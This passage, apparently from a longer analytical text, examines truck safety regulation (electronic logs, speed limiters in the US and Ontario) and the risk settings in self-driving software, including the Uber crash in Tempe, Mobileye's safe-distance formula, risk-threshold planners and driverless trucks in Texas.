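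Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. He told the trade magazine CCJ that he had compared the eight months before 1 April 2018 with the eight months after, and that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically. He credited telematics systems, which report a truck's speed to the carrier's office and are often bought together with electronic logs. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

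Both accounts could be true. Fleet drivers slow down if a manager can see their speed, but independent drivers have no manager. A fall in unsafe driving at fleets could hide a rise among independents if the two groups are counted together. This doesn't fully reconcile the accounts, because the large carriers in Scott's comparison had a small rise in unsafe driving. Any dramatic fall would have to come mainly from medium-sized fleets that were new to the devices.

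Bryan's result also mixes the effect of enforcement with the effect of the seasons, because he compared August to March with April to November. Scott and colleagues compared the same months in two years and had a comparison group. Their evidence on small carriers is better than his, but it does not show that the whole industry sped up.

Other drivers and carriers kept falsifying their hours. On 12 November 2026, FMCSA removed 133 logging device models from its approved list, the most it has ever removed at once. Lockridge (2026) reports in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* that some providers allegedly let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, because doubling the recorded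 speed halves the recorded driving time. A 520-mile trip driven at 65 mph then appears to take four hours instead of eight.

Manufacturers certify their own devices, which makes this kind of fraud easier to sell. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, now wants outside bodies to certify them. The allegations also imply that recorded violations understate real ones by an unknown amount. Better forgery may explain part of the improvement inspectors saw after 2017, but it can hardly explain most of it.

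### One top speed for the whole fleet

A speed limiter is a setting in the engine's control computer that cuts off extra fuel once the truck reaches a chosen speed. It is an early, simple example of a risk setting, an adjustable value in software that changes how much risk a machine takes. It has been a standard feature of electronically controlled truck engines since the early 1990s, so a carrier can switch it on for almost nothing. In a 2012 study for FMCSA, *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations*, Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues found settings between 62 and 70 mph. Surveys they cite found that 60 to 63 percent of fleets used limiters, while their own enquiries suggested 75 to 80 percent.

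Carriers and drivers have different interests in where the speed cap is set. A slower truck burns less fuel, and at most fleets the carrier buys the fuel. In a Transportation Research Board survey of fleets, 76 percent of limiter users judged the devices successful at saving fuel and 56 percent at reducing crashes. If a carrier lowers the cap from 70 to 65 mph, a driver can cover up to 55 fewer miles in an 11-hour day, which at 60 cents a mile is $33 in lost pay. In another survey, 81 percent of drivers said they would rather work for a company without limiters. Independent drivers, who can choose for themselves, typically leave the limiter off.

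Hanowski and colleagues studied whether trucks with speed limiters crash less. They collected crash records for 2007 to 2009 from 22 carriers and could use the data from 20. The sample was 138,000 truck-years, though summaries often call them trucks, so a truck that ran for three years counts three times. Reviewers who did not know which fleets had limiters read the files on 15,866 crashes and picked out the roughly 15 percent that a limiter could plausibly have prevented or made less severe. These were mostly high-speed crashes on roads with a limit of at least 60 mph, such as a truck running into the back of another vehicle.

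| Crashes per 100 truck-years | With limiters | Without limiters |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes a limiter could affect, all trucks pooled | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Crashes a limiter could affect, average across fleets | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes, all trucks pooled | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| All crashes, average across fleets | 11.2 | 9.1 |

After adjusting for differences between carriers, the fleets without limiters had 1.94 times as many of the relevant crashes. The common claim that limiters halve these crashes comes from this figure. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 3.49, so the data are consistent with anything from a trivial difference to a very large one. At most seven of the 20 fleets ran without limiters, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the truck-years.

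The main weakness is that the carriers chose for themselves whether to use speed limiters. A company that caps its trucks' speed may also train its drivers better or dismiss the reckless ones. Hanowski and colleagues reply that a better safety culture should reduce crashes of every kind, but the average fleet with limiters had no fewer crashes overall. This is a good test, and its result counts against a general difference in safety culture.

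Crashes that a speed limiter could affect made up 31 percent of all crashes at fleets without limiters and 13 percent at fleets with them. Limiters would produce such a gap, but it would also appear if the fleets without limiters spent more of their time on motorways. The researchers had no mileage figures, either in total or by type of road, so they could not separate the two explanations.

The flat overall crash rate has also been interpreted in two ways. Limiters may have prevented one or two crashes per 100 trucks a year, but this would lower the total only from about 11 to about 10, a change too small to detect with 20 fleets. Alternatively, drivers with limiters may have taken more risks elsewhere, offsetting the benefit.

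### Ontario's mandatory limit

Ontario's experience avoids the problem of self-selection because its speed cap was mandatory. From 1 January 2009, the province required carriers to cap most trucks above about 26,000 pounds at 105 km/h (65 mph), slightly above the 100 km/h limit on its main highways. A traffic simulation supported this choice, predicting safer traffic on uncongested roads with a cap of 105 km/h but almost no gain with a cap of 110.

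Plonka, Byrne and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks*, compared police crash records for 2006–2008 with those for 2010–2012 on behalf of the province's transport ministry. Among drivers whom police judged at fault in some way, they calculated the share who had been going too fast.

| Share of at-fault drivers who were speeding | 2006–2008 | 2010–2012 | Change |
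|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers, 100 km/h roads | 1.1% (46) | 0.3% (11) | −73% |
| Other drivers, 100 km/h roads | 3.7% | 2.6% | −30% |
| Truck drivers, 80 km/h roads | 1.4% (29) | 0.6% (9) | −59% |
| Other drivers, 80 km/h roads | 2.7% | 2.4% | −13% |

The 73 percent fall comes from 35 fewer drivers over three years, in a province where more than 9,000 truck drivers had crashed on such roads in the earlier period. Overdrive's *Crash data before and after the Ontario province's speed limiter mandate* points out that police officers know trucks have limiters and cars do not. An officer who believes a truck can't have been speeding may write down a different cause.

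The figures for 80 km/h roads matter most for judging whether limiters shifted risk to other roads. Drivers who lost time on the highway could have tried to make it up on these slower roads, where a limiter still lets them go 25 km/h over the limit. Plonka and colleagues found no sign of this, since speeding crashes among truck drivers appear to have fallen there too.

But the fall in speeding crashes on slower roads also weakens the case that limiters caused the fall on fast ones. On an 80 km/h road, a limiter only restrains a driver who wants to exceed the speed limit by more than 25 km/h. If speeding crashes fell by 59 percent where limiters could have little effect, the fall probably had another cause, such as stricter policing, the recession, or a change in how officers filled in forms. The limiters may still have caused part of the fall on the main highways.

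A survey from the United States, by contrast, suggests that limiters may shift speeding to other roads. Plonka and colleagues report that 88 percent of the 103 fleet safety managers in the Transportation Research Board's survey believed that their drivers were probably speeding on lower-limit roads to "make up time". But only about 7 percent of those approached replied, and respondents disagreed on whether limiters were the cause or the drivers would have sped anyway. Managers' opinions are also weaker evidence than crash records, even sparse ones. It remains unclear whether drivers of speed-limited trucks speed more elsewhere, but the better evidence suggests that any such effect is not large.

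Some drivers bypassed their speed limiters. In the year from August 2014, officers stopped 496 Ontario and Quebec trucks for speeding and checked their engine computers. In 48 percent of them, the limiter showed the legal setting. A driver can speed at that setting by entering a false tyre size or gear ratio, which makes the computer underestimate the truck's speed. A properly limited truck can also exceed 105 km/h downhill, so Plonka and colleagues go too far in treating this whole group as deliberate cheats. But about 13 percent of the group were doing 115 km/h or more, which a working limiter should prevent even downhill.

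Even with cheating on this scale, four-fifths of the 1,139 trucks that officers measured over six weeks were travelling at or below 105 km/h. Of 47 large buses, which need no limiter, 92 percent were above that speed. The sample of buses is small, but the contrast suggests that limiters slow trucks down, whatever their effect on crashes.

In 2009 the province charged Gene Michaud, a truck driver, for setting his limiter at 109.4 km/h. Backed by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), an American group for independent drivers, he argued in court that driving a truck that couldn't accelerate out of danger threatened his constitutional right to security of the person. A justice of the peace agreed in 2012. A higher court reversed the decision the next year, partly because of the American fleet data, and Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

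### The American proposal

The push for a speed limiter rule in the United States came partly from the trucking industry. In 2006, according to FleetOwner, the American Trucking Associations and the campaign group Road Safe America petitioned for a maximum of 68 mph. Schneider National and nine other carriers filed a separate petition. Many large fleets already had limiters, so a mandate would cost them little. It would also stop rivals from offering customers faster delivery or drivers faster trucks.

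FMCSA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle standards, published a joint proposal in September 2016 covering vehicles above 26,000 pounds. They asked for comments on speed caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph. The agencies estimated that a cap of 65 mph would save between 63 and 214 lives a year. They counted only the benefit of less severe crashes, because they could not estimate how many crashes a cap would prevent or cause.

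Supporters of speed limiters included many car drivers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which based its argument on the energy of a collision. OOIDA led the opposition. Its members feared that cars would run into the back of slower trucks or take risks to pass them, and that truckers would drive fewer miles and so earn less. Some commenters predicted that truckers would speed on surface streets to make up time. The Michigan Department of Transportation objected to what it saw as a national speed limit for trucks.

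The first Trump administration shelved the proposal. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Truck Speed Limiters Improve Highway Safety in Ontario* (2017) reports that OOIDA and an association of small carriers lobbied the transport secretary that year to drop the proposal, while the Trucking Alliance, a coalition of carriers, asked for a cap no higher than 65 mph. FMCSA tried to revive the idea in 2022 and received 15,638 comments, of which more than 15,000 opposed a rule and about 300 offered some support. The count shows how well independent drivers can organise, whereas the people at risk from speeding trucks have no comparable association.

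The agencies gave up both attempts on 24 July 2025. Their withdrawal notice, FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), gives several kinds of reason:

- **Safety evidence.** Automatic emergency braking may prevent some of the same crashes, the agencies still could not say whether a cap would cause more crashes than it prevented, and they doubted that results from other countries would carry over.
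- **Lost productivity.** A slower truck covers less ground in a legal day's driving, so carriers might put more trucks on the road. Small operators could lose profits, and the agencies could not predict the effect on mileage pay.
- **Authority.** Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, and more than half the states allow speeds above 68 mph on some rural interstates. A federal cap would in effect overrule them.

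The complaint about evidence is partly fair, because some of it comes from fleets that chose to use limiters and the Ontario result rests on a few dozen crashes. But uncertainty about the number of crashes doesn't by itself favour leaving speeds alone. The 2016 estimate left out prevented crashes, so better data could raise the estimate of lives saved as easily as lower it. The evidence on the feared rise in rear-end collisions is more direct. In Ontario, the share of trucks in crashes that had been struck from behind was 10.0 percent before the mandate and 10.5 percent after it. Plonka and colleagues also review studies of separate American speed limits for cars and trucks, which found no consistent harm.

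The objection about state authority differs from the others because no safety study could resolve it. The withdrawal does not leave the choice entirely to drivers, because operators can still limit their own trucks, as FMCSA and NHTSA note. In practice, a fleet driver's top speed depends on which company he works for, and other people on the road have no way of knowing what it is.

### What happens to the remaining pressure

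These cases suggest that limiting one choice can move risk elsewhere if the pressure behind that choice remains, but it doesn't always, and the new risk may not cancel the whole benefit. There is moderately good evidence that electronic logs shifted risk at small carriers from long hours to unsafe driving. Ontario's speed limiters led to tampering, but speeding did not visibly shift to other roads.

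A difference between the two limits may explain this. A speed cap lengthens a trip by a predictable amount, so the carrier can allow for it in the schedule. The limit on hours constrains drivers most on days when a warehouse has used up their spare time and nobody can move the appointment. Drivers are most tempted to hurry on such days, and small carriers with little bargaining power can expect more of them.

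In Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals*, the OOIDA Foundation warned that safety advocates might use Scott's results to argue for speed limiters. With both an accurate log and a working limiter set at 65 mph, the driver who left the dock at 12:30 could not speed on the interstate, and working past 8 p.m. would leave a record. He would have to park and deliver in the morning. That would be safer for everyone on the interstate that evening, but he would still have reasons to skimp on his vehicle inspection or drive too fast through the towns at either end.

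In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Karen Levy, who studies surveillance in trucking at Cornell University, says that many drivers see low pay and detention, the time spent waiting at warehouses, as the real problems. Electronic logs could help with detention because they record how long a truck waited, which gives the carrier proof when it bills for that time. Five years after the devices became mandatory, FreightWaves reported that they had not yet cut waiting times as hoped.

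## Risk settings in driving software, from Uber's test car to published formulas

A speed limiter stores one number, the maximum speed, while software that drives the whole vehicle contains many risk settings. Some determine how closely the vehicle follows other traffic, and others how it responds when its sensors detect a possible hazard. Engineers choose these values in advance, and outsiders rarely learn what they are. One set became public because of a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, where the ride-hailing company Uber was testing self-driving cars.

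### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.)

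The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was doing 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people to do that. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

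Uber set the software to treat a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

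| | March 2018 | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
| Limit on jerk | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Hard braking to soften a crash | No | Yes |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off | On |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Staff in the car | 1 | 2 |

Uber told investigators that it delayed braking because false alarms would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Such sudden braking can cause a crash behind the car. The company had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Unnamed employees told Business Insider that the self-driving unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive on a planned ride. Their account is weaker evidence than the NTSB's records, but the two are compatible, because false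 alarms would have spoiled the ride.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it predicted the collision. If it had started braking at once, with the braking building up at 5 m/s³, a rough calculation suggests that it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the later limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties, and the car would have had about a third of the energy it had in the actual crash. Better tracking would have helped much more. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and missed her.

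An attentive driver could also have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that the safety driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, but she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, and told investigators that this allowed it to run more test vehicles. The same staff could now cover up to twice as many cars, but there was no second person in the car to spot a hazard or notice that the driver was looking at a phone.

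The NTSB adds that people are very poor at monitoring automation and notice failures less often when they are rare. This safety driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The software's braking limits depended on an alert driver, but Uber did little to make sure there was one. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the video, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy.

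### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These findings don't assign legal blame.

Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. The prosecutor there wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

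Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a different phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had removed the second employee. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job, so the conviction is hard to call unfair. But she had no say over the delay, the braking limits or the staffing, and nobody who did was charged.

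### A formula for following distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has been more open, publishing a rule for how much room a vehicle should leave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the approach, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. No driver can avoid every crash, because others may hit a car that is boxed in on a motorway. The goal is therefore for an automated car never to cause a crash.

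For a vehicle following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap *d* is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear vehicle and *u* the speed of the front one. The formula assumes that the front vehicle suddenly brakes at *B*, and that the rear vehicle starts braking after a response time *ρ*.

- *vρ* is the distance the rear vehicle covers at its current speed during the response time.
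- ½*aρ*² is the extra distance it covers if it happens to be accelerating at *a* during that time.
- (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) is its braking distance, starting from the higher speed it has now reached and slowing at *b*.
- *u*²/(2*B*) is the distance the front vehicle covers while it brakes. The formula subtracts this because the rear vehicle can use that stretch of road too.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Whenever the actual gap falls below *d*, the rear vehicle must start braking at *b* or harder within *ρ* and continue until the gap is safe again.

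The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. A vehicle starts with a safe gap. Before it can hit anything, the gap must become too short. When that first happens, there is still just enough room to stop, by the definition of *d*, so a vehicle that responds properly either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument then applies for the rest of the trip.

The guarantee fails if the front vehicle brakes harder than *B* or the rear vehicle can't manage *b*. Both values are assumptions that somebody has to choose. Suppose a truck follows another vehicle at 29 m/s (65 mph), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 1 m/s² and *B* = 6 m/s². If its operator assumes it can brake at 4 m/s², the gap is 14.5 + 0.1 + 108.8 − 70.1, or about 53 metres. If the operator assumes 5 m/s², the braking distance falls to 87.0 metres and the gap to about 32.

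In a lane full of identical trucks, the number that could pass a point in an hour is the distance one truck covers in that time (104,400 metres at this speed) divided by the gap plus the truck's 22-metre length.

| Assumptions (m/s²) | Gap | Trucks per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 4, *B* = 6 | 53 m | 1,390 |
| *b* = 5, *B* = 6 | 32 m | 1,950 |
| *b* = 4, *B* = 8 | 71 m | 1,120 |
| *b* = 5, *B* = 8 | 49 m | 1,470 |
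| *b* = 4, *B* = 6, with *ρ* = 1 second | 72 m | 1,110 |
| *b* = 4, *B* unlimited | 123 m | 720 |

Raising *b* from 4 to 5 lets 41 percent more trucks through but doesn't change how hard they can brake. If a truck 32 metres behind another vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² and the vehicle ahead brakes at 6, the truck will still be going about 30 mph when it hits that vehicle, which will have almost stopped.

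The operator gains less from the shorter gap than one might expect from these figures. A truck following at 53 metres travels just as fast as one following at 32, though other drivers will cut in front of it more often. Everyone on a crowded road shares most of the benefit of the extra capacity, whereas the operator gains directly from every minute saved by driving faster.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that with a very high *B*, the assumptions almost always hold, but the vehicle drives extremely defensively. In the extreme case, it has to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. They therefore argue that regulators should set reasonable values, with different ones for humans, machines and bad weather. This would suit Mobileye, since a carmaker that followed an official rule would have a good defence in court. The proposal is still sensible, because *B* is an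 assumption about how other people drive, and those people have an interest in its value.

Weather makes it hard to choose fixed values. If ice halves both braking rates in the first row of the table, the gap grows from 53 to 92 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that using a single worst-case distance for all conditions would produce a vehicle few people want to use. But to adjust the distance, the vehicle must estimate the road's grip and the other vehicle's braking ability. The proof depends on these estimates, and both can be wrong.

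There is also no purely technical way to decide how defensively a car should drive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a logical analysis of the Mobileye rules, points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Mobileye's own follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), treats the choice more casually. It adapts the formula to human-driven cars and suggests that a few drivers who want full control could switch the system off and "be exposed to a higher level of accident risk", though this would also put the people in front of them at greater risk.

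### A maximum risk for each path

The safe-distance formula contains no probabilities, so it gives the same distance whether a front vehicle brakes at *B* once a day or once in a lifetime. Another approach estimates how likely each bad outcome is and how much harm it would do.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that the ethics of self-driving cars should be treated as risk management. Public debate had concentrated on versions of the trolley problem, in which a car must choose between killing one person and killing several others. Such dilemmas are rare, and they assume that the outcome of each choice is certain. Ordinary driving distributes risk all the time. A car passing a cyclist can move closer to the cyclist or closer to oncoming traffic, and its position changes who is in more danger, even if nobody gets hurt.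 Risk management weighs the probability and severity of harm in such everyday choices, and it covers the dilemmas as extreme cases. It also requires someone to put numbers on harms and decide how much each person's risk counts, though the trolley problem makes the need for such decisions more obvious.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into working software. Several times a second, a planner has to choose the vehicle's path for the next few seconds. Theirs does it in four steps:

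1. It generates many possible paths.
2. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user nearby, as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, which a statistical model fitted to US crash records calculates from the speeds, masses and angle of impact. The risk to a person is the highest value reached along the path.
3. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a fixed threshold, the maximum acceptable risk, drops to a lower level.
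4. It takes the paths at the highest level available and picks the one with the lowest cost.

A car may therefore exceed the maximum acceptable risk only when every path would, because it has to take one of them. If it is behind a cyclist and overtaking would exceed the threshold, it must stay behind. The software chooses among acceptable paths by weighing risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but when no path is acceptable, it considers only risk.

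The risk part of the cost combines four principles. It penalizes average risk, large differences in risk between people, and the worst possible injury, however unlikely. It also gives somewhat less weight to risks faced by people who created the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, leaving out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only its own vehicle's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. In the simulated crashes, though, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about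 the same with both. There were few crashes, so this is weak evidence against the ethical planner. But its lower risks were partly to be expected, because the test scored it with the same risk estimates it was designed to reduce.

A limit on the risk of each path also doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the threshold allows a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, and each of 10,000 vehicles makes 100 manoeuvres a day at that threshold. The fleet would seriously injure one person a day on average, even though every manoeuvre stayed within the limit. A regulator would need a second limit, on the risk per mile or per year.

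The threshold might not have saved Herzberg either. It applies to estimated risk, and Uber's software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until just before the crash. Geisslinger and colleagues count only the uncertainty about where other people will move, not the chance that the system has misidentified them. They work out how to apply the threshold and the weights but, like Mobileye, leave the values to others, in their case to a social consensus among road users.

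### Fast or accurate

*Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) examines an earlier stage, before the software has identified what is in front of the vehicle. A self-driving car combines readings from many sensors, which may disagree. Reconciling them takes time, and the vehicle keeps moving while it computes. Engineers have to decide how certain the software must be before it acts.

Every system of connected computers trades speed against accuracy. Social media sites favour speed, so comments sometimes appear in the wrong order, while cash machines favour accuracy and make customers wait for the bank to confirm the balance. A car needs both, and the right balance depends on its surroundings, so Cooper and Levy call the tradeoff a "movable dial dependent on context". On an empty country road it may be safer to slow down and check, but in a busy city an extra half-second of checking could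 kill someone who steps off the kerb.

In the safe-distance formula, computing time is part of *ρ*. At 65 mph, with *b* = 4 and *B* = 6, an extra half-second of computing adds about 19 metres to the safe gap. An operator can therefore gain accuracy by allowing more computing time, but the longer gap takes up more road. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) examines a design in which some of the driving software runs on computers outside the vehicle. Network delay then also counts towards *ρ*, and each tenth of a second adds nearly 4 metres to the gap.

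Cooper and Levy argue that this balance is a policy choice, though it looks like a technical detail. If manufacturers make it alone, they in effect decide how much safety to trade for efficiency without public debate. Cooper and Levy contrast the US Food and Drug Administration, which demands evidence before a drug goes on sale, with NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, which lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and relies mainly on recalls after sale. They want computer scientists to build tools that show regulators how a vehicle makes the tradeoff. Regulators could use these tools to write standards in advance and, after a crash, to distinguish a reasonable compromise from a bug. Without them, a manufacturer could blame its negligence on the unavoidable limits of computing.

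The Tempe crash is the paper's main example, but it fits the argument less well than the paper suggests. The paper describes a car that failed for over six seconds to resolve a conflict between its sensors, but the NTSB's record shows that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg and discarded her earlier positions each time. More computing time would not have fixed that. The one-second delay is a better example, because Uber used that second to check for false alarms, giving up a faster response for accuracy when a crash was imminent.

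Anyone could have understood Uber's rule without special tools, since it only said that the car waits one second before emergency braking and never brakes hard just to soften a crash. But Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, let alone to disclose such rules. Regulators mostly need the power to ask companies about obvious settings like these, though better tools would help with subtler ones.

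### Whether risk tolerance is one number

The closest thing to a single parameter that makes a fleet bolder or more cautious is the exchange rate between time and risk in a planner like Geisslinger's. If the planner ignores comfort and fairness and adds up a penalty for each second of delay and a penalty for each unit of risk, it will choose a faster path whenever the extra risk is smaller than the time saved multiplied by the ratio of the time penalty to the risk penalty. If that ratio is one hundred-millionth of a serious injury per second, the planner accepts one expected serious injury for every 28,000 hours it saves. If an hour of a truck's time is worth $100 to the operator, that ratio values avoiding a serious injury at roughly $2.8 million, even if the operator never considered the figure.

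In practice, the risk depends on several settings that can't be neatly reduced to one. Even the safe-distance formula has four parameters besides the speeds. Assuming *b* = 4 and *B* = 6 gives nearly the same gap as assuming *b* = 5 and *B* = 8, but the first choice is more dangerous behind a car with excellent brakes, and the second is more dangerous in a truck whose own brakes are worn.

Settings can also make one another more dangerous. Uber's delay would have mattered less if Volvo's emergency braking had been on, and both the delay and the disabled braking would have mattered less with a second person in the car. An engineer or manager could defend each choice on its own, but no single number in the software recorded their combined risk. The NTSB traced Uber's part in the crash to an inadequate safety culture and found that the company had removed layers of protection.

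Learned systems make the setting even harder to find. A neural network trained on recordings of human driving may keep a certain distance but contain no distance value that an engineer could change, because its caution comes from the examples and the training objective. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other traffic will move, combines the two approaches. It uses the Mobileye formula with some fixed values, such as a reaction time of 0.8 seconds on highways, but infers limits on acceleration and braking from vehicles' past movements. One aim is to avoid being too conservative.

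This makes the predictions more realistic, but a planner that took its safety margins from the same data could underestimate how hard cars can brake, because drivers seldom brake as hard as they can. If the planner set *B* at 6 when a car in an emergency can manage 8, the gap in the truck example would be about 18 metres too short, and nobody at the company would have chosen to take that risk.

An operator can keep some direct control by adding a fixed rule on top of the learned behaviour. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and similar rules suit this because they give conditions to check rather than instructions for driving, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex controller normally drives. If the gap falls below the safe distance, a monitor switches control to a simpler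 controller that brakes, then switches back once there is room to spare. The operator can't specify everything the complex controller does, but it can choose when the simple one takes over. The safe distance depends on *b*, the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so an operator that promises passengers a gentle ride also needs a longer gap. The monitor still relies on the sensors to detect the vehicle ahead.

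Operators also control settings outside the driving code, including where and in what weather the vehicles run, how fast they may go, how many people supervise them, and when a new version is ready for the road. Top speed has the largest effect because it influences almost every kind of crash. When Uber cut its test speed from 45 to 25 mph, it reduced the car's kinetic energy by 69 percent, whether or not the software correctly identified a pedestrian.

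Operators can't easily measure the effect of a small change on deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They calculate that demonstrating this on the road would take around 30 billion miles, and that a change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a fleet of 10,000 driverless trucks that were only as safe as human-driven ones would have about fifteen fatal crashes a year, so it would need roughly 28 years at each of two settings to detect a 20 percent difference reliably. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla, which have changed how assertively their commercial vehicles drive, have to judge most changes by minor crashes, near misses and simulations. These produce results much sooner, but a setting that reduces scrapes and unnecessary hard braking, which Uber's delay was meant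 to prevent, may not reduce deaths by the same amount.

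## Driverless trucks in Texas

Several companies now haul freight in Texas using self-driving trucks with nobody at the wheel. Aurora Innovation has focused on long highway routes. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, was chief technology officer of the Google project that became Waymo. Aurora (2026) told investors that its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, always on time and without a collision that the company attributes to its software.

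### Who runs trucks without a driver

Aurora started running driverless trucks in spring 2025 on about 240 miles of Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. That October it added a 600-mile lane from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). In March 2026 it cleared its software to drive alone between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, and in a July release Aurora (2026) reported ten driverless routes across the southern states. The fleet is still small. Trucking Dive reported five driverless trucks in late 2025, and Aurora expected 20 to 25 by the end of September 2026 and 200 by the end of the year.

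An observer rode in the cab for many of those 440,000 miles, though Aurora still counted the trips as driverless. Paccar, which makes the trucks in Aurora's first fleet, had asked for the observer because it was worried about prototype parts. No regulator required one. In July 2026 Aurora launched a second fleet, built on another manufacturer's truck, with nobody in the cab. One of its first jobs is to carry sand for oil wells between Midland and Monahans in West Texas.

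Kodiak AI had ten driverless trucks working for Atlas Energy Solutions, an oilfield sand supplier, by autumn 2025. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the trucks did 5,200 hours of paid driverless work. Guthrie (2026) reports in *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks* that Kodiak was still preparing to launch unsupervised highway runs in December 2026. Gatik makes short deliveries in smaller trucks. Black (2026) rode eight miles between two shops in Denison, Texas, in a Gatik truck with an empty driver's seat for a Bloomberg column, *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads*. He reports that Gatik's trucks have had no traffic accidents and that another company, Bot Auto, has also begun commercial runs.

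Aurora's record of no crashes in 440,000 miles is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. J.B. Hunt's drivers had 1.7 crashes per million miles after their pay rise. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.75 crashes over 440,000 miles and have a 47 percent chance of having none. Hunt's count included crashes that other people caused, which Aurora leaves out.

Fatal crashes are so much rarer that the record provides almost no evidence about them. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 170 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatal crash rate was below the national average for combination trucks. Two hundred trucks, each driving the 225,000 miles a year that Aurora projects, would need nearly four years. Even then, the comparison would favor the driverless trucks because they keep to straight interstates and tolerable weather.

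### Decisions that pass to the operator

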